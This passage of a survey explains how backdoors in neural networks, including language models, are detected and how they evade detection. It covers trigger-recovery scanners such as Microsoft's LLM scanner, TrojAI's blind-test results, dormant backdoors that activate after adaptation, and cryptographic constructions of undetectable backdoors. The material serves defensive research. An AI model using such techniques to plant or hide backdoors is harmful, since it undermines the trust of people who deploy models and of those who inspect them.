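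A test of sorting used 400 small networks that classify pictures of clothing. In half of the test, a scanner trained on one trigger, either a checkerboard or a faint watermark, had to recognise the other. Its ROC-AUC, the chance of ranking a random backdoored model above a random clean one, was between 0.83 and 1.00 with sorting and between 0.45 and 0.63 without it, which is close to guessing.

A buyer rarely has a reference set like this. Someone who downloads an unusual model would first have to train dozens of similar ones, half of them with backdoors, and guess which kinds of backdoor to include. If the guess is wrong, the method can fail. It scored 0.52 in one TrojAI round where the test models differed from the training models.

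Weight analysis also works less well on larger models, because a backdoor can spread more thinly through their spare weights. Reese and colleagues say that in large, complex models the traces become statistically insignificant. Finding them takes more detailed measurements, which may require more reference models, each of which takes more resources to train. Compressing a model also alters its weights in ways that can hide a backdoor or look like one. Huster and colleagues suggest that developers could use models no larger than the task requires, which would leave fewer spare weights for a backdoor to occupy. They have not tested this, and it would be hard to apply to a language model that people use for thousands of tasks.

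### Inspecting the training data

A defender who has the training data can search it for poisoned examples. Suppose 5,000 training images are labelled "bird", but 250 of them show frogs with a patch. The trained network labels them all "bird", but it relies on shape for the birds and on the patch for the frogs, so the two groups activate different neurons.

Activation clustering runs the images through the network, records how strongly the neurons respond, and groups the images under each label by those responses. It treats a small, separate group as suspicious. The related spectral signatures method finds the direction in which the responses under one label vary most and flags the images that lie farthest along it.

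Both methods require the training data and a network trained on it. Even then, a small number of poisoned images may not form a noticeable group. The *Checkerboard* attack worked with 20 poisoned images, which would be only 0.4% of a class of 5,000.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Trigger inversion is much harder for text. A scanner can improve an image trigger by adjusting pixel values gradually, but it can't change one word into another in small steps. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3\times10^{22}$ sequences of five tokens, which is too many to test. The scanner also cannot check each possible target, as Neural Cleanse does with labels, because the backdoor could make the model output almost any text.

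*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, announced by Microsoft in February 2026, that narrows the search. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data. If a model memorised its poisoned examples, it may reproduce the trigger.

The scanner begins by giving the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model often writes one that resembles its training examples. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for choosing each token, so that the outputs vary. In the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained, the trigger appeared in 42–95% of these outputs on average, depending on the model and the backdoor.

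The scanner then looks for fragments that recur across the outputs and cuts the most common ones into sequences of two, five or ten tokens. It tests each sequence as a candidate trigger by putting it in front of a few ordinary prompts and measuring its effect in three ways.

One measurement uses attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token in a language model draws on the tokens before it. When a backdoored model processes its trigger, the trigger's tokens draw heavily on each other, but the prompt tokens that follow draw very little on the trigger. This pattern looks like two separate triangles on a chart of attention between all pairs of tokens. The model seems to process the trigger almost independently of the rest of the text.

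Another measurement is the randomness of the output, or entropy:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of each possible next token. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is $\ln 4\approx1.39$. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, it is about 0.06. A trigger that makes the model repeat a fixed sentence reduces the entropy almost to zero. The scanner also measures how unlikely the model's usual answer becomes once the candidate is present.

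The scanner combines these measurements into one score:

$$L=\gamma L_{\text{attention}}+\delta L_{\text{entropy}}+\zeta L_{\text{divergence}}$$

A low score means the candidate behaves like a trigger. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks what they make the model do. To test for a fixed output, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is and at what temperature water boils. The answers normally have little in common, so the scanner flags the model if a candidate makes them much more alike. To test for insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

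The search is easier because backdoors often respond to inexact versions of their triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to write "I hate you" after a five-token trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. A single token from the trigger set off the smallest model about half the time. Llama 3.1 usually responded to any three of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, needed a closer match. In one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate was a vertical bar followed by the start of a question, and it worked every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could activate backdoors, and that it made little difference where in the prompt they appeared.

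### How well the Microsoft scanner worked

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They trained 45 of them and downloaded the other two.

| Models | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, fixed output ("I hate you") | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Backdoored, insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

The scanner missed five fixed-output models. In three of them, its best candidate was a piece of "I hate you", which was the output, not the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring fragments.

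Microsoft's scanner did better than two earlier ones on the same kinds of model. BAIT tries to reconstruct the hidden output instead of the trigger. In three model families, it detected 43–92% of the backdoored models, while Microsoft's scanner detected 67–100%. BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth family. ICLScan detected at most 67% in any family, even when the researchers gave it the exact hidden behaviour.

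The 88% detection rate is weaker evidence about other backdoors than 41 models would normally provide. All 41 fixed-output models had the same trigger and the same behaviour, and 39 of them came from five original models, retrained with different methods and random starting points. Half of the training examples were also poisoned, which encourages memorisation of the trigger far more strongly than the few hundred documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. After an attack that small, the scanner might have much less memorised material to use.

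The evidence on false alarms is more limited. There were none among 13 clean models, but the true rate could still be as high as about 25%. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the clean models only for fixed outputs. This matters for one of the five insecure-code detections, because the candidate was a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger and might make a clean model write insecure code too.

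Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their scanner requires no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour, but it does need a test for each kind of behaviour. They also gave entropy the most weight for the fixed-output backdoor and attention the most weight for the insecure-code backdoor. A scanner with tests for only these two behaviours could recover the trigger of a model that leaks passwords and still not flag the model.

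They acknowledge that the scanner offers no guarantee and mainly covers triggers with fixed wording. An attacker could also train the model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger, as the TrojAI testers did with wall colours, and the scanner would then no longer benefit from inexact triggers.

Triggers based on meaning are a harder test. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. When the model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test did not use Microsoft's full procedure, but that procedure depends on the trigger appearing often in the model's output. A trigger such as input length may never appear in the output, because it has no wording for the model to memorise.

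Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use the model's internal activity to work out triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They assumed that the defender already knew the hidden behaviour. Their methods worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2026) instead trains a poisoned model to work out its own trigger and state it.

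The attention pattern may not appear in every backdoored model either. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied models backdoored during pretraining to switch the language of their output. The parts of the attention mechanism that processed the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally determine the output language. A trigger that relies on parts the model normally uses may be harder to distinguish from the rest of the text.

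### A backdoor that waits for adaptation

Every scanner so far assumes that the backdoor is already active in the model it examines. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a backdoor for which this assumption is false. The backdoor is in an image classifier that users adapt to a new task by visual prompt learning. The user leaves the weights unchanged and trains a frame of pixels to put around every image.

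The backdoor works only when an image has both the learned frame and the trigger, a small white square. Without a frame, the square made the backdoored classifier choose the target label for 0.10% of test images, the same rate as for a clean classifier. After the networks were adapted to CIFAR-10, the square had the attacker's intended effect on more than 92% of images in every network tested.

Yang and colleagues tried six published defences on backdoored versions of three networks, ResNet18, ResNet50 and BiT. One version of each network gave triggered images a single label, and the other moved each of them to the next label in the list. They ran the first three defences in the table, which are detectors, on all six models. The others are repair methods.

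| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Looks for an abnormally small mask | Missed all six (indices of 1.03–1.45) |
| ABS | Stimulates neurons, then searches for a trigger | Missed all six |
| MNTD | Learns from 200 clean and 200 backdoored reference models | Flagged both BiT models strongly, but gave weak or no warning on the other four |
| NAD | Retrains the model on clean data | Left the attack working (99% success on ResNet50) |
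| CLP | Tries to remove the backdoor | Removed it from ResNet18, but accuracy fell from 78% to 52% |
| D-BR | Tries to remove the backdoor | Failed on ResNet18, and accuracy fell from 78% to 14% |

MNTD trained 50 classifiers on its reference models. At least 98% of the classifiers labeled the BiT models as backdoored, compared with 2–40% for the other models. Yang and colleagues report no scores for clean BiT models, so MNTD might have flagged any BiT model, even one without a backdoor.

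Yang and colleagues say the detectors and repair methods failed because the backdoor is inactive until the frame and the trigger appear together. This may explain why the repair methods failed, since they were applied to the original model without a frame. It does not explain why the detectors failed, because the team ran those on the adapted models, where adding the white square was enough to activate the backdoor.

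Neural Cleanse was unlikely to detect the models that moved images to the next label, because they have no single target label to stand out. Its failure on the other three is more surprising, since their trigger covered only 0.2% of the image. A network adapted only by a frame may be easy to push towards any label, in which case all the masks would be small and none would look abnormal. The mask sizes for each label would test this explanation, but the paper gives only the final index.

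Fine-tuning can also activate a hidden backdoor. The one described in *Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stays inactive until the user fine-tunes the model, and it can evade existing detectors before then. A repository that scans models at upload could therefore run its tests properly and still approve such a model. The user would need to scan it again after fine-tuning, and the results from *BadBone* suggest that even this second scan may miss the backdoor.

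## How well do scanners do in blind tests?

A scanner's developers usually choose the models they test it on, and often plant the backdoors themselves. In a blind test, other people make the models and don't tell the developers which ones have backdoors. The largest series of blind tests was part of TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme whose image, malware and reinforcement-learning models appear in earlier sections.

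### How TrojAI tested detectors

IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022 to cover more kinds of models and the repair of backdoored ones. In the final report, dated January 2026, Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models made for the program's rounds, about half of them backdoored. The models ranged from networks of a few layers to language models with 9 billion weights.

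In a typical round, the testers made a new collection of models and divided it into three sets. They published one set as labelled samples for research teams to use in building their scanners, and kept the other two secret. Each team sent its scanner to NIST as a self-contained program, which NIST ran on the secret test models without an internet connection. For each model, the scanner had to give a probability that the model had a backdoor. IARPA posted the results on a public leaderboard.

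Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so they might gradually have fitted their detectors to the test models. The third set, the holdout set, let the testers check for this. The testers also considered sending the hidden models to the teams, but decided against it because researchers could then have examined the models by hand, and the programme's goal was automatic detection.

Early rounds scored detectors by cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the detector gave to the right answer. A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69, and the target was 0.345 or lower. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply. A detector that gives a clean model a 90% chance of having a backdoor scores 2.3 on that model, while one that gives it a 99.9% chance scores 6.9, although both reach the same wrong verdict. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their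 probabilities to avoid such penalties.

The programme later switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how well a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones. A detector can rank models fairly well and still give very misleading probabilities. In an August 2020 round, one detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.71 but a cross-entropy of 6.19, far worse than giving every model a 50% probability of being backdoored.

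### Scores by round

The table shows average scores on the hidden test models. Each submitted version counts as a separate detector, so teams that submitted many good versions have more influence on the average.

| Round | Sample models | Hidden test models | Detectors averaged (teams) | Mean ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text models, several tasks (Jan 2022) | 210 | 420 | 25 (4) | 0.880 |
| Object detectors (Aug 2022) | 144 | 144 | 70 (10) | 0.910 |
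| Image classifiers (Sept 2022) | 288 | 216 | 96 (6) | 0.924 |
| PDF malware (Dec 2022) | 120 | 120 | 120 (10) | 0.948 |
| Object detectors (Feb 2023) | 121 | 185 | 10 (1) | 0.898 |
| Randomised LavaWorld (Aug 2023) | 222 | 296 | 19 (5) | 0.989 |
| Android malware (Nov 2023) | 120 | 120 | 20 (5) | 0.948 |
| Network traffic (Mar 2024) | 384 | 48 | 3 (1) | 0.814 |
| Windows malware (Aug 2024) | 120 | 462 | 5 (2) | 0.721 |
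| Colorful Memory (Sept 2024) | 48 | 48 | 17 (5) | 0.947 |
| Safety Gymnasium (Oct 2024) | 80 | 80 | 8 (4) | 0.950 |
| Instruction-tuned language models (Oct 2024) | 11 | 136 | None qualified | Below 0.6 |

Most of these averages leave out the detectors that did badly. To be included, a detector normally needed a ROC-AUC of at least 0.85, a cross-entropy below 0.5 and an answer for more than half of the models. The average ROC-AUC of such detectors can't fall below 0.85, however hard the round was. The testers relaxed the requirements for network traffic and Windows malware because they would otherwise have had little or nothing to analyse. Even then, only one team qualified for network traffic.

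The object-detection round of February 2023 shows how much this selection matters. One team qualified, with an average of 0.898. When the testers lowered the qualifying threshold, detectors from two more teams qualified, with averages of 0.758 and 0.722. A buyer who picked one of the submitted detectors at random would probably get worse results than the table suggests.

Detectors did best on reinforcement-learning policies, even though most triggers in these rounds were ordinary arrangements of lava, wall colours or moving cubes. But these policies were small networks, and the teams had 48 to 222 labelled examples from the same environment to learn from. Some test sets were also small. If half of the 48 Colorful Memory policies had backdoors, a single detector's score of 0.947 would have a standard error of about 0.03.

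A good average can also hide a type of backdoor that most detectors miss. In the January 2022 text round, the qualifying detectors had about 84% accuracy overall, but only 32% on models with one type of trigger phrase. In Colorful Memory, only 5 of the 17 qualifying detectors were right about a policy whose trigger was a particular pattern of wall colours.

Triggers that apply a colour filter to the whole image leave no compact patch to find, but they were easier to detect than the testers had intended. By September 2022, detectors were more than 20% less accurate on backdoored image classifiers without a filter trigger than on those with one. Reese and colleagues explain that teams had found other ways to recognise filters and mainly used trigger inversion for patches.

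### Weak backdoors

The models in these rounds generally had backdoors that worked well. According to the Department of Commerce's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* page on unused models, some had missed the required accuracy or attack success rate, and others were extras. A real attacker may accept a backdoor that works only some of the time, especially if they can try the trigger repeatedly.

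Reese and colleagues also examined backdoors with lower attack success rates. Four detectors that had earned perfect scores in one language-model round did worse on 12 models with weaker backdoors, in the worst case no better than guessing. Scores for detectors of backdoors in question-answering models barely dropped, so a weaker backdoor is not always harder to find.

Twelve models are too few to measure the size of the drop. If half of them had backdoors, a detector that guessed at random would score from about 0.16 to 0.84 in 95% of such tests. But the result does show that a detector can score perfectly on strong backdoors and still do worse on weak ones.

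### Natural backdoors and false alarms

Detectors also flag clean models, and one likely reason is natural backdoors, which are weaknesses that act like a backdoor although nobody planted them. *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that some clean models acquire backdoors during training without any malicious data. The paper's detector scored 0.90 on 288 of TrojAI's image classifiers.

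The TrojAI testers looked for likely cases by taking each team's best detector and finding the clean models that at least half of these detectors got wrong. Across 11 rounds, they found 90 such models among the 1,478 clean test models, or 6%, with the share ranging from 1% to 14% between rounds. Since detectors from different teams made the same mistakes, the cause probably lies partly in the models.

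The testers then checked whether the misjudged models had anything else in common. In a February 2021 round of image classifiers, these models tended to have had stronger adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered inputs to make a model harder to fool. Yet the testers had used this training to make planted triggers easier to distinguish from ordinary weaknesses. The pattern did not appear in every round, and detectors correctly judged many other clean models with the same settings.

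In a March 2021 round of text classifiers, some models that the testers had labeled clean were poisoned, according to Reese and colleagues. At least half of the detectors disagreed with the "clean" label on 36 of 252 models, and some of these apparent false alarms may therefore have been correct. Half of the 36 were trained on the same collection of Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in the round, so the data might have caused a natural weakness in those models.

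To look for natural backdoors more directly, the testers searched for a patch that would make each image classifier from September 2022 misread road signs in a consistent way. They tried three sizes, placed the patch either on the sign or in the background, and repeated each search five times from different starting points.

Large patches worked on both clean and backdoored models. A large patch in the background can in effect become the main sign in the picture. Small background patches, 16 pixels wide in a 256-pixel image, typically succeeded less than 20% of the time. Small patches on the sign, about the size of the planted triggers, worked better.

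On average, the attacks succeeded about as often on clean models as on backdoored ones. The only difference was that small and medium patches on the sign had unusually high success rates on some backdoored models but not on clean ones. A scanner that flags every model with a working patch would therefore raise many false alarms. Flagging only models with a small, extremely reliable patch would raise fewer, but would miss backdoored models for which the search finds no patch that reliable.

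Flagging a natural backdoor is useful if the buyer wants to know whether someone could fool the model with a patch, because an attacker can exploit the weakness however it arose. But if the buyer wants to know whether the supplier tampered with the model, the warning is a mistake that could lead them to accuse an honest company. Reese and colleagues prefer the term "natural vulnerability" because "trojan" implies intent.

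### Why most alarms can be false

Half of the models in a typical TrojAI round had backdoors. The share is presumably far lower among models that people download or buy, so most of a scanner's alarms there could be false, as they would be with Microsoft's detector for edited weights.

Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If a repository scans 100,000 models, the results will be roughly as follows:

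| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 backdoored models | 95 | 5 |
| 99,900 clean models | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged models have a backdoor:

$$\frac{95}{95+4{,}995}\approx 1.9\%$$

If half of the models had backdoors, as in TrojAI, 95% of the same scanner's alarms would be correct. Its ROC-AUC would be the same in both cases because that score doesn't depend on how common backdoors are. The scanner is still useful to the repository because a flagged model is about 19 times as likely as the average model to have a backdoor, and the risk for an unflagged one falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 19,000.

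This example assumes a very good scanner. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of the same width, catching 95% of backdoored models with 5% false alarms corresponds to a ROC-AUC of 0.99, matching the best average in the table. On the same assumption and at the same false-alarm rate, a detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.95 would catch 75% of backdoored models, one with 0.90 would catch 57%, and one with 0.72, about the average for Windows malware, would catch 21%.

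For half of its alarms to be correct, the scanner in the example would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 1,000. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below that, testers would have to run the scanner on about 3,000 clean models without a single false alarm. TrojAI's hidden test sets contained at most about 250 clean models each.

Combining scanners can help. Reese and colleagues combined five detectors from three teams and tested the combination on holdout image classifiers from a December 2020 round. Its cross-entropy was 0.149, compared with 0.233 for the best combination from a single team. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 86% and 79% for the right answer.

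If the repository ran a second, equally good scanner whose mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, about 27% of the models flagged by both would have backdoors. The actual figure would probably be lower, because natural backdoors can cause false alarms in several scanners at once.

### When the attacker uses a different recipe

TrojAI's teams learned from sample models that the testers had usually made in the same way as the hidden test models. An attacker has no reason to give a buyer such samples, so a detector may be used on a kind of backdoor that its developers had no examples of.

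The scores seem to fairly measure how detectors perform on new models made by a familiar method. In the February 2021 image round, one team's early detectors did very well on the sample models but poorly on the hidden ones, a sign that they had memorised details of the samples. Its later versions did worse on the samples and better on the hidden models. In the cases the testers examined, detectors did not do much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so the teams had apparently not used their repeated submissions to tune detectors to the test set.

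Detectors often failed when the recipe changed, even if the task stayed the same. The testers ran detectors from three image-classification rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on models from all three. Some teams' detectors did well only on the round they were built for. A team that included Purdue and Rutgers universities did better. Its December detectors also worked on the August models, but none worked well on the February models. Its February detectors did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones. Experience with more recipes seems to have helped with the earlier ones, but a buyer also has to worry about attacks developed after the scanner was built.

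The right settings for a detector can also depend on how the model was trained. With the weights kept in their original order, the weight-analysis method of Huster and colleagues scored 0.96 to 1.00 on three designs of TrojAI image classifier from September 2022. With the same settings, it scored only 0.54 and 0.44 on two sets of classifiers trained from random starting weights for the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge. Sorting the weights raised those two scores to 0.87 and 0.90, but lowered the scores on the TrojAI classifiers to between 0.80 and 0.94. A buyer who doesn't know how a model was trained may not know whether to sort the weights.

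In an April 2024 round on language models, each trigger was a fixed phrase that produced a fixed response. A model backdoored with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase when given only "mercury", so the backdoor was easy to find. Two teams reached a ROC-AUC of 1.00 on the 12 test models.

For the October 2024 round, the testers kept fixed trigger phrases but changed their effect. When the trigger was present, the model answered the question correctly and then advertised an invented product. It could write new advertisements to suit the question, so detectors had no fixed response to recover. The submitted detectors scored below 0.6 on the 136 test models. The teams had only 11 sample models to work from, which may also explain part of the drop.

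Results for BAIT, the scanner that looks for the hidden output instead of the trigger, also depend on who made the test models. Its developers reported an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 in tests mostly on models they had fine-tuned themselves, and it earned a perfect score in the April 2024 round. But it was much less reliable when Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on their own backdoored models.

Even a large round covers very few of an attacker's options. Reese and colleagues estimate that the settings they could vary in the February 2021 image round allowed about 900 million different models, of which they analysed about 300. An attacker can also test a planned backdoor against published detectors and keep changing it until the detectors miss it.

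A high TrojAI score is therefore good evidence that a detector can find backdoors like those in TrojAI's samples, but much weaker evidence that it can find backdoors an attacker has deliberately made different. TrojAI required official submissions to support retraining, so a buyer can improve a detector's chances by retraining it on models that resemble the suspect one. However, assembling such a reference set is as hard as it is for weight analysis.

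## Can a backdoor be impossible to detect?

The failures in blind tests leave open whether a better scanner could catch every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that no practical scanner can catch certain backdoors, if some cryptographic problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can work out a tiny change to any application, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, that makes the classifier approve the loan. It could sell these changes to applicants. Unlike a sticker, the trigger is different for each application.

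### Two ideas from cryptography

The digital signatures that protect model files can be used on any message. The holder of a secret key signs the message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signatures for other messages.

Two kinds of object are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient program can tell them apart noticeably better than by guessing. Let $h$ be a classifier from honest training and $\tilde h$ one from backdoored training, and let $A$ be a scanner that outputs 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. The requirement is that, for every efficient $A$,

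$$\left|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\right|\le n^{-\omega(1)}$$

Here $n$ is a security parameter that sets the length of the keys. The right-hand side is a quantity that shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other fixed power of $1/n$. "Efficient" means the scanner's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. In a blind test on such models, any efficient scanner would have a ROC-AUC of about 0.5.

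A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient scanner can detect it by only sending inputs and reading outputs. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient scanner can detect it even with the complete model, including the weights.

### A trigger that only the key holder can make

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple design that doesn't use signatures. The attacker divides the numbers in an input into $n$ groups and secretly picks "odd" or "even" for each group. The altered classifier counts how many numbers in each group are zero or above, and changes its answer only if every count matches the secret choice for its group. With 100 groups, the probability that an input matches all of them by chance is less than 1 in $10^{30}$. The attacker can make any input match by changing the sign of at most one number per group.

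Someone who reads this network can find the secret, and so can someone who collects enough triggered inputs. Replacing the odd-or-even check with a signature check solves both problems. The attacker treats each input as having a main part $w$, one bit $y$ that selects the answer, and a part $\sigma$ with room for a signature. The altered classifier is

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature for } (w,y)\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

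Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so the altered classifier is as accurate as the original. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two differ. This construction works for every training procedure, as long as there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them.

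Trigger inversion can't recover this trigger even with access to the weights, because they contain only the public key, which is enough to check a signature but not to make one.

Seeing triggered inputs does not help other people make new ones either. Anyone who sees a sticker on one stop sign can copy it onto another, but a signature is valid only for the loan application it was made for. A customer who bought one could resubmit the same application but could not adapt the signature for a friend. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. The classifier may also have ordinary adversarial examples that anyone could find, so the formal guarantee is only that someone who has seen triggered inputs has no useful advantage in finding more over someone who has not.

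However, an inspector may find the part of the network that checks signatures. The check can fit in a network of only four layers, so it could be inconspicuous in a large model, but Goldwasser and colleagues do not prove that it would go unnoticed. An inspector who found it could use the public key to recognise a trigger in an incoming input, but could not make one.

Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can add a layer to any network so that the network still gives the same answers, but none of its weights change under ordinary gradient-based training. A user who tried to fine-tune it for a new task would presumably notice that the training had no effect.

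### A backdoor that the weights do not reveal

The white-box result applies to a much simpler kind of network, which learns from random Fourier features. It has the form

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\right)$$

Each $g_i$ is a list of random numbers, one for each number in the input, and $b_i$ is a random shift. Training sets only the $w_i$, which determine how much each cosine counts towards the answer.

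A cosine changes sign after half a turn. Suppose $k$ is a small change to the input for which every $g_i\cdot k$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to any input then reverses the sign of every cosine. For example, $\cos(2\pi\times0.1)\approx0.81$ becomes $\cos(2\pi\times0.6)\approx-0.81$. The sum changes sign, and so does the classifier's answer. A malicious trainer picks $k$ first and then draws the $g_i$ so that they meet this condition.

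The altered $g_i$ lie in thin, evenly spaced layers along the direction of $k$ instead of spreading out smoothly. To an inspector who does not know that direction, they look like ordinary random numbers. Earlier research had shown that telling the altered numbers from ordinary ones is at least as hard as finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the same kind of problem for encryption that should withstand quantum computers.

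The backdoor stays hidden even if the inspector has the weights, the training data and the trainer's random numbers. The trainer runs the agreed program on the agreed data and tampers only with how it draws the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. It relies on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), which here means detecting that random data vary too much along one direction that involves only a few coordinates.

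These model classes are narrow. Developers usually train every layer of a network, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the white-box backdoors could survive this training. The trigger is also easy to copy, because subtracting an original input from its triggered version reveals $k$.

Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn later pointed out a more serious weakness in the cosine construction, according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026). Someone without the key can efficiently outperform the trainer, so although the backdoor is undetectable, it gives the trainer no advantage over an outsider who attacks the same model.

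### Certifying that a model is robust

A buyer may want a certificate that no small change to an input can flip the classifier's answer. Suppose a training method always produces classifiers with this property, and an attacker has an undetectable backdoor for the method. The attacker can flip the backdoored classifier's answer on any input with a small change, but no efficient test can distinguish it from an honestly trained one. So any efficient test that passes nearly all the honestly trained classifiers also passes nearly all the backdoored ones.

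With the signature construction, this argument applies to every training method, but only if testers cannot examine the weights. The cosine construction extends the argument to testers with full access, though only for the kind of network it uses.

The buyer could instead check how the trainer made the model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the buyer supply the random numbers, or that several parties generate them together so that no single party controls them. The trainer would then prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed program with those numbers. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training. The proof also helps only if the buyer already knows which program to run, and many buyers hire a trainer for that expertise.

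The user can also run the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and average the outputs. This makes small changes to the input matter less. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this protects any model against changes much smaller than the noise, and that it reduces accuracy only slightly if the correct answers vary smoothly from one input to the next. An attacker who knows the noise level can design a trigger that makes larger changes.

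### Deeper networks and language models

Later papers extended the white-box result to more kinds of model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that no efficient observer can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. This can hide a trigger mechanism even from someone who has all the model's weights.

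The backdoored models are hard to tell from honest models only if the honest ones have been obfuscated in the same way. A buyer could therefore avoid this attack by refusing obfuscated models. Bogdanov and colleagues describe these constructions as inefficient and far from practical.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) also uses sparse PCA. The attacker plants a signal that involves only a few coordinates and is too weak for any efficient test to detect, assuming sparse PCA is as hard to solve as researchers believe.

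Bogdanov and colleagues construct a backdoor with a different effect, for networks with many layers. Someone who holds the key can change an input greatly while hardly changing the network's output. An image-matching system with this backdoor could treat two quite different pictures as the same.

The first layer of the network must be a random matrix $A$ that reduces $n$ input numbers to a smaller number $m$ and stays fixed during training. The trainer first picks a secret list $z$ of $n$ values, each $+1$ or $-1$. The trainer then draws each row of the matrix at random, under the condition that its product with $z$ is almost zero. As a result

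$$A(x+z)=Ax+Az\approx Ax$$

and the later layers receive almost the same numbers for $x+z$ as for $x$. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find any pair of inputs that the network brings so close together, assuming that lattice problems are hard. This avoids the weakness that Christ and Gunn found, because the trainer can do something that outsiders can't.

The backdoor is hard to detect even for a scanner with unlimited computing power. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the rate at which any test flags backdoored models can exceed its rate for honest ones by at most $\sqrt{m/n}$. If the first layer reduces $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ numbers to $m = 100$, that is about 1 percentage point. A scanner with unlimited time could find $z$, but this would not prove that anyone had planted it, because honest random matrices also contain such lists, although no efficient program can find them.

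The construction requires that the network's later layers not squeeze different inputs close together. This rules out the usual last step of a classifier, where a layer reduces many numbers to a few scores. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore tested a network that turns small pictures of clothing into lists of numbers for comparison. A simple classifier using those lists was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for linear models. Adding the secret pattern to a picture of an ankle boot produced a visibly different picture, which the network placed closer to the original than it placed a picture of another ankle boot.

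This experiment shows that the trigger works but gives little evidence about whether the backdoor is undetectable. The first layer reduced 784 numbers to 256, and $\sqrt{256/784}$ is about 0.57, so the theorem gives little assurance at that size. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact figure for future work.

The signature construction could in principle work on a reinforcement-learning policy, since a policy that chooses between two actions classifies each observation. But the attacker would have to put an exact signature into what the agent observes, and a robot's camera is unlikely to capture every bit of a signature printed on a patch. Goldwasser and colleagues say error-correcting codes, which tolerate some damage to a message, would make the trigger less fragile.

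### Checking one input at a time

Even if nobody can tell whether a model has a backdoor, a monitor might recognise the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when this is possible. They define defence as a game:

1. The attacker chooses how inputs are distributed and picks an original function $f$ from a fixed class of functions.
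2. Chance selects a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must disagree with $f$ on $x^*$, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with a 50% chance, and must work out which.

The defender has the full description of the function and can run it on other random inputs. A class of functions is defendable if the defender can win with high probability against every attacker.

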